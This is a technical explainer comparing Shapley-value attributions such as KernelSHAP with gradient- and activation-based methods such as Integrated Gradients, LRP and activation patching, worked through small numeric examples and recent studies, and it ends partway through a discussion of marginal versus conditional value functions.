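# Shapley-Value Explanations and Internal Attribution: What Each Measures and Why They Disagree

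## Two ways to give credit for a prediction

An attribution divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model into a list of scores, one for each input or each internal part. A bank might use one to find which entries on a form moved a lending model towards refusal, and an eye doctor might use one to see which region of a retinal image drove a diagnosis. Attribution methods fall into two loose families. Black-box methods, such as the widely used KernelSHAP, run the model on chosen inputs and use only the outputs. White-box methods, such as Integrated Gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also use the model's gradients, activations or weights (explained below). These methods can disagree about the same prediction even when none of them has a bug.

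Attribution methods can disagree even on a function of two variables. Let f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2), and take the input (1, 3), where the output is 1. Assigning credit requires a baseline for comparison, so take (0, 0), where the output is 0. Three common methods split the credit for this increase of 1 in three different ways.

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
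| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose x1 is the number of bicycle frames and x2 is the number of pairs of wheels, so that one frame and three pairs make one bicycle. Leave-one-out is the change in output when one feature alone returns to its baseline value. Removing either the frame or all the wheels leaves no bicycle, so each feature scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although there is only one bicycle. The Shapley value is a feature's average added effect over all the orders in which the features could arrive. Whichever part arrives second completes the bicycle, and each part comes second half the time, so each feature scores 1/2. IG raises all the features from the baseline in proportion and credits each with the part of the output's rise that came through it. There are always three pairs of wheels for every frame, so the number of frames limits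 the output throughout, and x1 gets all the credit.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and used this example to compare it with the Shapley value. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) argued in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that giving all the credit to the smaller input can hide the fact that both inputs matter to a minimum, and they added a rule to their own method, DeepLIFT, to handle such cases. The choice depends largely on what the scores are for. IG suits a workshop deciding what to order next, because it credits the frames, which are in short supply. Two suppliers sharing the revenue from the one bicycle have a good case for half each, which is the Shapley result. Leave-one-out shows whether either part was dispensable.

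### What an attribution needs before it can start

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of features and returns a number. Features may be the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text. The person computing the explanation chooses how finely to divide the input into features. This choice affects how much computation is needed, since treating each pixel of a 100 by 100 image as a feature gives 10,000 features.

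Most models return more than one number, so someone must choose which number to explain, called the target. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the logit as the target, while Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for an output between 0 and 1. This choice can change the scores. Suppose there are two classes whose logits start at 0, and two features each add 2 to the first class's logit while the second class's logit stays at 0. With the first class's logit as the target, leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 2, and the scores add up to the total change of 4. With its probability as the target, the two features together raise the output from 0.50 to 0.98, but removing either one lowers it only to 0.88. Each feature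 therefore scores 0.10, and the scores add up to 0.20 rather than the total change of 0.48. The conversion to probabilities has created an interaction, an effect that depends on both features jointly, which was absent from the logit. With a probability as the target, a feature can also receive credit just for lowering the logit of a rival class.

The baseline is the reference input that a method compares with the actual input. It is often a black image for image networks and a vector of zeros for text networks, but users can choose another. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" If the baseline for the minimum at (1, 3) is changed to (1, 0), a frame is already in the workshop and only the wheels are new. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and IG then all return (0, 1), so IG gives all the credit to x2, which got none with the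 earlier baseline. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the baseline with the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), for which IG returns (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). KernelSHAP commonly averages over a background set, which is a sample of data rows, instead of using a single baseline.

A gradient needs no baseline. It gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature alone changes slightly. For the minimum of x1 and x2 at (1, 3), the gradient is (1, 0). A small increase in x1 raises the output by the same amount, while a small increase in x2 has no effect. Because the gradient describes only small changes around the input, it can fail to reflect the effects of larger ones. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are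 1, the gradient is zero for each.

Leave-one-out fails on the same network because either input alone is enough to keep the output at its maximum. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, had earlier described this problem using the logical expression (1 OR 1). Hiding either value still leaves the answer certain to be 1, so leave-one-out gives neither value any credit. They used the Shapley value instead, treating a hidden value as equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected answer is then 3/4 when both values are hidden, and the remaining 1/4 is split equally, giving each value 1/8. Leave-one-out therefore counts the credit twice for a minimum, where both inputs are necessary, and gives none for an OR, where either is enough.

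Completeness rules out both kinds of miscounting. An attribution is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the baseline output. This property is called efficiency in game theory, summation-to-delta in the DeepLIFT paper, and local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced KernelSHAP. Completeness is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it does little to identify the right attribution. For the minimum of two inputs at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the scores (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and even (100, −99) are all complete.

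Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) give a more realistic example in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP requires the scores to sum to the output itself, which is a closely related constraint. One rule that satisfies it divides the output in proportion to the size of each input's term, ignoring the sign. Every pixel then appears to support the prediction, even those that counted against it.

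### What "black-box" and "white-box" run together

White-box methods examine how a network computes its output. A neural network computes in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier layers, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given run.

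Different networks can compute the same function. Network A computes the minimum of x1 and x2 as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), and network B computes it as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1). They agree on every input, so querying them for outputs cannot distinguish them, but at (1, 3) the ReLU unit has activation 0 in network A and 2 in network B. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. On the baseline run from (0, 0), the unit's activation is 0 in both networks. Patching that value into the run on (1, 3) leaves network A's output at 1 but changes network B's from 1 to 3.

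The labels "black-box" and "white-box" describe what access a method needs. People also tend to take them to mean whether the scores depend on how the network is built, and whether the credit goes to inputs or to internal parts. These are three separate properties, and one does not reliably predict the others.

| Method | Access it needs | What the scores depend on | What receives the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
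| KernelSHAP | Outputs on chosen inputs | The function only | Inputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients of the target | The function only | Inputs |
| LRP | Activations and weights | The implementation too | Inputs, with scores for hidden units on the way |
| Activation patching | Reading and overwriting activations | The implementation too | Internal parts |

Access is mostly a practical matter. KernelSHAP works on any model one can run, including a tree ensemble or a remote service. IG needs a model with usable gradients, which standard neural-network software can compute. LRP needs the activations and weights, plus a rule for each kind of layer, and activation patching requires changing the computation partway through. Access to a model's internals can save a lot of computation. Following a single order of arrival for the Shapley value takes one model run per feature, or 10,000 for the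 small image above, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were usually enough for IG. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass after the network has run on the input and the baseline.

Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function receive the same attribution. KernelSHAP has this property, given the same settings and random samples, because it uses only the network's outputs. IG has it too, and the two-family picture is most misleading here. In practice, IG computes gradients from inside the network, but their values depend only on the function, so someone with only query access could estimate them by changing each input slightly and observing the output. IG therefore belongs with KernelSHAP when methods are grouped by what their scores depend on.

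LRP and DeepLIFT do not have the property in general. Sundararajan and colleagues built a pair of networks to show it:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two formulas give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), IG returns (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT returns (1.5, −0.5) for the network that subtracts 1 late and (2, −1) for the one that subtracts it early, and LRP's scores also differ between the two networks. Sarpong and Commey, who compare the properties of about two dozen methods, also list KernelSHAP and IG as implementation invariant, but LRP and DeepLIFT only under certain conditions, such as a particular rule or architecture.

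Whether that counts against LRP depends on what one wants to learn. Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as a defect. Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on little more than the random starting point, and they see no reason for an explanation to change as a result. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, want methods that can distinguish two models with the same behaviour when one computes it through robust features and the other through a brittle shortcut.

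The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If one model relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, the two models are different functions, even if they have agreed on every test so far. A black-box method could in principle detect the difference, but only if it queried the right inputs, which are hard to find. If two networks agree on every input, only a method that depends on the implementation can distinguish them. Even then, LRP's scores may differ as much because of its rules as because of anything interesting in the network.

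A method can credit inputs or internal components, and this choice is largely independent of the arithmetic used to divide the credit. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort methods by technique and find that the same few techniques are applied to both inputs and internal components. KernelSHAP uses the Shapley value to divide credit among inputs, while Neuron Shapley uses it to divide credit among neurons, which requires access to the inside of the network. Similarly, conductance extends IG to hidden units. So a method can use Shapley values without being black-box, and can use gradients without describing the mechanism. According to Barez and colleagues, SHAP and IG both indicate which inputs matter for an output, but neither describes the computation that links those inputs to the output.

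### Where the methods came from

The older approach comes from economics. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and it became a central concept in cooperative game theory (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to classifiers by treating feature values as the players. They wanted one explanation method that would work for different classifiers, and they used sampling to avoid evaluating every subset of features. LRP came out of image recognition in 2015, when Bach and colleagues set out to show which pixels a classifier had relied on. The 2017 papers on SHAP, DeepLIFT and IG then connected the two approaches. Lundberg and Lee placed DeepLIFT, LRP and the earlier Shapley methods in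 a single class of additive explanations, and offered KernelSHAP as a way to estimate Shapley values from outputs alone. IG's formula matches a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Shapley had published in 1974.

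## Computing a KernelSHAP explanation

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running a model on many altered copies of one input and fitting a linear regression to the outputs. In each copy, a subset of the features, called a coalition, keeps its actual values while the other features count as absent. An exact calculation needs the output for every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. KernelSHAP therefore usually uses a sample of them, which introduces random error into the estimates.

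### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in coalition S are present. The rule that produces v is the value function, and it has to define what absence means. The simplest rule sets each absent feature to its baseline value, though other rules exist and can change the scores considerably. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

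The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of feature orderings in which the members of S come before i and all the others come after it. The M features have M! orderings, and |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! of them meet this condition. The second bracket is the difference that adding i to S makes. The formula therefore averages the effect of adding i over every ordering.

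For f = x1x2 + x3 at the input (2, 3, 4), with a baseline of zero for each feature, the output is 10. x3 adds 4 in every ordering of the features. x1 adds 0 if it comes before x2 and 6 if it comes after, so it adds 3 on average. The subset formula gives the same value. x1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and to {x3}. It adds 6 to {x2}, which has weight 1/6, and 6 to {x2, x3}, which has weight 1/3, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3. The same reasoning applies to x2, so the Shapley values are (3, 3, 4).

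The usual argument for dividing credit this way is that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores sum to the total change in output.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition scores zero.
- Linearity: adding two value functions together adds their scores.

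In the example, the axioms determine the answer without the formula. Linearity lets us handle the x1x2 and x3 terms separately. By the dummy axiom, x3 gets no credit for the product, and x1 and x2 get none for the x3 term. Efficiency then assigns 4 to x3 and leaves 6 for x1 and x2, who get 3 each by symmetry.

Lundberg and Lee stated a uniqueness theorem with a different set of properties. Besides completeness, they required missingness and consistency. Under missingness, a feature absent from the explained input scores zero. Consistency means if a model changes so that a feature's effect on every coalition rises or stays the same, that feature's score must not fall. They built on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who had also assumed symmetry, and argued that symmetry was redundant.

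Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed with a counterexample that Lundberg and Lee's three properties do not uniquely determine the Shapley value. The counterexample adds features in a fixed order, such as x1, x2, x3, and credits each with the resulting change in the model's output. This rule satisfies all three properties, but for a product of three features it gives the last one all the credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third. Applied to x1x2 + x3 at (2, 3, 4), it returns (0, 6, 4). The uniqueness theorem holds if symmetry is added back as an assumption.

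The error does not affect KernelSHAP's arithmetic. Sundararajan and Najmi's broader objection matters more in practice. They point out that the axioms allow only one way to divide a given value function but do not determine which value function to use. Two analysts who choose different baselines can therefore get different scores, even though both sets satisfy every axiom.

Whether the axioms suit explanations is partly a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee tested this by asking 52 people to divide money among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The men together earned $1 for each correct answer by the best scorer, and the Shapley division of the resulting $5 is (3, 2, 0). People's divisions agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with those from DeepLIFT or from LIME, an earlier black-box method. This is decent evidence about how people share money,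 but weaker evidence about what they need to know about a neural network.

### From the formula to a regression

LIME fits a small linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input, and weights the copies by a rule of thumb. KernelSHAP keeps this procedure but uses weights that make the regression return Shapley values. It has six steps:

1. Choose the target, the features, and a baseline or background set.
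2. Draw coalitions, writing each as a row of M ones and zeros for present and absent features.
3. Build the altered inputs by filling in each absent feature from the baseline, or from every row of the background set in turn.
4. Run the model on these inputs. With a background set, average the outputs over its rows to get one value per coalition.
5. Give each coalition of s features the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
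6. Find the scores that minimise the weighted squared error when the sum of the scores in each coalition, plus a constant, predicts the coalition's output.

The regression's constant term must equal the output with no features present, and its scores must sum to the total change in output. Both constraints follow from the weight formula, which gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions.

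Among the remaining coalitions, the weights are largest for very small and very large ones. With 10 features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Many programs draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights. They must then count every draw equally in the regression, because the sampling has already applied the weights.

With three features there are only eight coalitions, so the example needs no sampling. The six middle ones all have weight 1/3.

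| Features present | Input to the model | Output | Weight | Prediction from scores (3, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Constraint | 0 |
| x1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |
| x2 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 4) | 4 | 1/3 | 4 |
| x1, x2 | (2, 3, 0) | 6 | 1/3 | 6 |
| x1, x3 | (2, 0, 4) | 4 | 1/3 | 7 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 3, 4) | 4 | 1/3 | 7 |
| All | (2, 3, 4) | 10 | Constraint | 10 |

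Call the three scores a, b and c. They must sum to 10, so the prediction for x2 and x3 together, b + c, equals 10 − a. The model's output for that pair is 4, which makes the error 6 − a. Rewriting the other two pairs in the same way gives a total squared error of

a² + (6 − a)² + b² + (6 − b)² + 2(c − 4)²

The weights are equal, so they do not affect where the minimum lies. The minimum is at a = 3, b = 3 and c = 4, which sum to 10 as required. These are the same scores that the formula gives.

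Four of the eight predictions are still wrong by 3. Adding one score per feature cannot reproduce a product, so this error remains even though the regression used every coalition. As with the minimum, leave-one-out gives x1 a different score, 6, which is twice its Shapley value.

### How much the scores vary from run to run

Twenty features have about a million coalitions and thirty have about a billion. Each coalition also needs one model run per background row, so 1,000 sampled coalitions with 100 background rows require 100,000 runs. Some kinds of model have shortcuts. For a linear model with baseline values equal to the feature averages, each score is the feature's coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. General neural networks have no comparable formula, so KernelSHAP has to sample coalitions.

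If KernelSHAP uses only four of the six middle coalitions in the three-feature example, the scores can depend on which four it draws. With {x1}, {x2}, {x3} and {x1, x2}, the regression returns (2.4, 2.4, 5.2). With {x1}, {x3}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, it returns (2.4, 4.8, 2.8). The most important feature is x3 in the first run and x2 in the second. The score of x3 is wrong in both runs, although x3 adds exactly 4 to every coalition, because an unbalanced sample lets part of the interaction between x1 and x2 affect its score. Both sets of scores sum to 10 because the constraint forces them to, so checking the sum cannot reveal sampling error.

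Drawing each coalition together with its complement, such as {x1} with {x2, x3} and {x2} with {x1, x3}, gives exactly (3, 3, 4) from four coalitions. The errors cancel here because no interaction involves more than two features. With larger interactions, pairing usually reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

Sampling error consists of variance, the spread of the estimates from run to run, and bias, the distance between their average and the true value. The bias of the original KernelSHAP shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey that draws on earlier analysis by Covert and Lee. In experiments, this bias already appears negligible at moderate sample sizes, and a modified version of KernelSHAP has no bias at any size. Variance is therefore the main concern. The typical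 random error falls roughly with the square root of the number of coalitions sampled, so halving it takes about four times as many coalitions.

A single run of KernelSHAP does not normally show how large its variance is. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and the same background set, then compare the spread of each score with the score differences that matter. If two features swap places between runs, their ranking is not reliable. Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times on two decision trees. With the same number of model evaluations, KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates than a method that directly samples the effect of adding each feature, particularly when they added a penalty that pushes small scores towards zero.

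The choice of background rows is a second source of randomness, and measuring its effect requires separate repeated runs with different rows. Chen and colleagues consider random rows safe when the background set is large, and suggest clustering the data to choose representative rows when it is small. Repeating the runs will not reveal a mistake they all share, such as an unsuitable baseline or a bug. Running the same code on a linear model, where the exact scores are known, is an easy way to catch some bugs.

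### Exact values and guaranteed bounds

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for computing guaranteed upper and lower bounds on Shapley values for neural networks. The method groups coalitions by fixing some features as present and others as absent. For each group, it calculates the least and the most that the feature of interest could add to any coalition in the group. It then weights these limits by each group's share of the Shapley formula and adds them up to get a range that must contain the true Shapley value. It keeps splitting groups until the range is narrow enough.

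For x1 in the example, the first group contains every coalition without x1. Adding x1 to any of them has an effect between 0 and 6, so the score for x1 is also between 0 and 6. The method then splits the group by whether x2 is present. The effect is always 0 without x2 and always 6 with it, and each half carries half the weight, so the score is exactly 3. The method never has to consider x3 separately. It saves work on real networks in the same way, by finding large groups of coalitions across which the effect is constant or nearly so.

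Verified SHAP computes the limits by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer, which requires the network's weights. It is therefore a white-box method for computing the quantity that KernelSHAP estimates from outputs alone, and it cannot be used on a model available only through a remote service.

Boetius and colleagues divided one image of a handwritten digit into an 8 by 8 grid and treated the 64 squares as features. This gave more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, yet the method computed the exact scores in 34 seconds. The problem was probably easier than one would expect from the number of coalitions, because many squares in such an image are already black, and replacing them with a black baseline changes nothing.

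Tabular datasets with 100 background rows were harder. The method computed exact values for up to 25 features in about five minutes. For a dataset with 60 features, it brought every score to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but could not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it failed to produce tight bounds. Up to about 20 features, evaluating every coalition was faster.

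Where the method works, it can be faster than measuring KernelSHAP's error through repeated runs. On a dataset about mushrooms, 100 KernelSHAP runs with the largest sample that fitted in memory took 346 seconds, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds. The exact values also allow a fair test of newer estimators. One of these, LeverageSHAP, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP on the three datasets that Boetius and colleagues present. The networks were all fairly small, so repeated runs remain the practical option for large ones.

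### When SHAP credits pixels that the network ignores

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) reports what looks like a serious failure of SHAP. Kar and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The units either fire or stay silent at each time step, and the connection weights are binary (0 or 1) or ternary (−1, 0 or 1). Some pixels have zero-weight connections to every hidden unit, so they cannot affect the output. The researchers computed scores with the open-source SHAP library and called a pixel relevant if its score passed a threshold in either direction. On average, 47% of the pixels they called relevant could not affect the output.

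They attribute this to SHAP being a black-box method, but lack of access to the weights cannot fully explain it. Changing a disconnected pixel never changes the output, so the pixel adds zero to every coalition and its exact Shapley value is zero. This holds for any baseline and any background set, so an unlucky choice of background rows cannot be the cause. The exception is a value function that fills in absent pixels with values inferred from the present ones. It can credit an ignored pixel for carrying information about its neighbours, but KernelSHAP does not normally use such a function.

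Sampling error can produce exactly this kind of mistake. Remove the x3 term from the example, leaving f = x1x2, but keep x3 as a feature that the model ignores. With the coalitions {x1}, {x2}, {x3} and {x1, x2}, the regression returns (2.4, 2.4, 1.2). A fifth of the credit goes to a feature with no effect. The study's own figures also point to sampling:

| Sample size | Average computing time | Share of "relevant" pixels that were disconnected |
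|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 37% |

The 47% is the average of these three shares, so it depends on which sample sizes the study included. A hundred times as many samples should make random errors about ten times smaller, but the share fell by only about a third. A very low threshold could explain this slow decline, because even tiny errors would then count as relevance.

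The implementation could also contribute. Kar and colleagues do not say which of the library's explainers they used, what the background set was or where they put the threshold. Some of their networks convert pixel brightness into random spikes. If the explained function included that step, two runs on the same image could give different outputs, and a disconnected pixel could appear to have an effect. Sampling error is the most likely main cause, but the published details are not enough to tell how much the implementation added.

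A direct test would be to switch a disconnected pixel on and off while holding everything else fixed, including the random spikes. The output would not change, so any estimator that averages such paired differences would give the pixel a score of exactly zero. The study also suggests that KernelSHAP users can gauge the size of the random errors from the scores of features that a model is known to ignore. A threshold for relevance should be well above these errors.

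### Language models: random answers and expensive queries

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, studied how this randomness affects Shapley values. Their prompts listed a patient's symptoms, each treated as a feature, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. They scored each answer by how close it was in meaning to the answer to the full prompt, using a separate model that represents text as vectors.

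Shapley scores satisfy efficiency, meaning they add up to the total change in the model's output, because terms cancel when the formula is summed over all features. The output for each coalition other than the empty and full ones appears with both positive and negative signs. If the program queries the model again each time it needs the same coalition, the outputs may differ. The terms then no longer cancel, and the scores can fail to add up to the total change. Naudot and colleagues fix this by storing the first output for each coalition and reusing it, which also reduces the number of queries.

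| Method | Queries for n features | Queries for 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new answer every time | n × 2ⁿ | 10,240 |
| Shapley formula, stored answers | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of w features | (n − w + 1) × 2ʷ | 64 for w = 3 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 |

The sliding window calculates Shapley values among a few neighbouring features while keeping all the others present, then moves along the prompt and averages the results. It takes much less computation than the full calculation, but no longer guarantees efficiency or symmetry. In tests with 4 to 10 symptoms, its agreement with the full calculation varied more than the stored-answer method's and less than leave-one-out's. The tests used only one model, and the full calculation used as the reference was itself random.

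Storing answers makes the sums work out, but a new run with an empty store can give different scores. An irrelevant symptom can also receive credit, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws. This noise is harder to notice in KernelSHAP because its constraint makes the scores add up however random the outputs are. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise but requires proportionally more model calls. If the model's output probabilities are available, it is often better to use the probability of one fixed answer as the target, which avoids drawing answers at random.

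Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used the second approach with models that answer questions about images. They calculated each model's probabilities for the possible answers and measured how much each part of the input shifted them towards the answer the model would give without the image. One image can take up more than a thousand tokens, so they grouped neighbouring image patches into single features, but kept each question token as its own feature. They included the instructions and formatting in every coalition.

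Grouping features reduces the number of coalitions, but it can also change how the credit is divided. For the product x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with baseline zero, each feature scores 1/3, so x1 and x2 together score 2/3. If x1 and x2 are treated as a single feature, that feature scores 1/2. An analyst should therefore choose groups that make sense as units, such as sentences or objects, and report the groups with the scores.

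Even with grouping, KernelSHAP took 23 seconds and 1,500 model runs per example on a model with 8 billion parameters. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network that predicts the scores directly in 0.13 seconds, using two runs of the main model. Its results correlated with KernelSHAP's at about 0.99, but this was for one summary number per example, so the individual token scores may agree less well. KernelSHAP with only 200 runs took 3.3 seconds, gave a slightly higher correlation, and required no training. The small network is therefore worth training mainly when there are many examples to explain.

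Price is often the obstacle to explaining commercial models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that explaining 50 prompts with LIME, at 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They propose using explanations of a cheaper model instead. They first test, on a sample of prompts, whether these explanations predict the expensive model's answers to altered prompts at least 90% as well as the expensive model's own explanations do. Then, for each new prompt, they check that the two models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they compute the explanation by querying the expensive model.

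Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. For KernelSHAP with the best paid stand-in, their figures imply savings of about 79% on multiple-choice exam questions and 93% on short factual ones. The savings are smaller when the target is cheaper, falling to about 69% on the multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o mini.

Liu and colleagues also used the stand-in explanations to decide which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts. For chemistry questions, they could remove 41% of the examples while keeping at least 90% of the model's performance, compared with 49% using explanations of GPT-4o itself and 29% using random deletion. This supports using stand-ins to shorten prompts, but it is weaker support for treating their scores as GPT-4o's own Shapley values, because two models can give the same answer while relying on different parts of a prompt.

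## Choosing what an absent feature means

Most models need a value for every feature, so an analyst who treats a feature as absent has to put something in its place. The value function determines the replacement. Three value functions are in common use, and they can produce different Shapley values for the same prediction even when every calculation is exact.

### Three value functions

Let x_S be the actual values of the features in coalition S, and let R be the set of absent features. The three definitions are:

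- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is the baseline.
- Marginal: v(S) = (1/K) × Σ f(x_S, b_R), where the sum runs over the K rows b of a background set.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over data in which the features in S have the same values as in the explained input.

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and the coalition contains only the floor area, 200 square metres. A single baseline always fills in the same number of rooms, such as four. The marginal value function averages over the room counts of all houses in the background set, including one-room flats. The conditional value function averages only over houses of about 200 square metres, most of which have many rooms.

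Some papers call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs that real data occupy.

Marginal Shapley values are the average of the single-baseline Shapley values over the background rows. For each row, all the absent features should take their values from that row. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features that are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The average of the product x1x2 is 1/2 over whole rows, but 1/4 if each feature's value comes from a separately chosen row.

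If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions agree, because knowing some features gives no information about the others. In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, then assumed independence to make the averages easy to estimate. KernelSHAP therefore computes marginal values, so the paper's definition may not describe the scores it produces. TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, offers more than one value function, but recent releases default to the marginal one, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

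### When one feature copies another

The difference is easiest to see with a feature that the model ignores. Let f = x1, where x1 is a fair coin flip and x2 is an exact copy of it. The data then contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features present | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
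| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only when x2 alone is present. The marginal value function still draws x1 from all the data, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional value function uses only data in which x2 is 1, where x1 is also 1, so the output is 1. Adding x2 first raises the conditional output by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing. The Shapley value of x2 is the average of these two changes, 0.25, and the same calculation gives 0.25 for x1.

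The conditional result credits x2, even though the model never uses it. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function rather than the model, because adding x2 to a coalition changes that coalition's value under the conditional value function. But most people who read that "unused features score zero" will think of features that the model doesn't use, and those can have nonzero conditional Shapley values.

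Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They trained a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values still gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features, while single-baseline Shapley values gave them zero.

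The result came partly from correlation and partly from how Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages. They used only patients whose known values exactly matched those of the patient being explained. If each of a patient's values is unique in the dataset, knowing any one feature leaves that patient as the only match. The first feature added then gets the whole change in output, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have given all ten features equal scores. Counting similar patients as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar they have to be. Better estimates can reduce this matching problem but can't remove the one caused by correlation, which occurs in the copied-feature example even though the distribution of the data is known exactly.

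### True to the model or true to the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used the copied-feature example to argue for marginal values. They distinguish the features of a real person or object from the numbers someone enters into a model. A person's age may affect their income, but changing the age on a form does not change the income on it. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them and leave the distribution of the others unchanged.

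In Judea Pearl's notation, this is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks values that are set rather than observed. It equals the marginal value function. The conditional value function also changes the distribution of the absent inputs, so it mixes their effects with those of the inputs in the coalition. The argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the world, because it concerns only the model's inputs and output.

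Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal Shapley values had smaller errors than conditional ones. This result adds little to the argument because they defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argued for conditional values, pointing out that marginal values can differ between two models that give the same output for all real data. In the copied-feature example, the models x1, x2 and 101x1 − 100x2 all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Their marginal scores at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (50.5, −50), but their conditional scores are all (0.25, 0.25).

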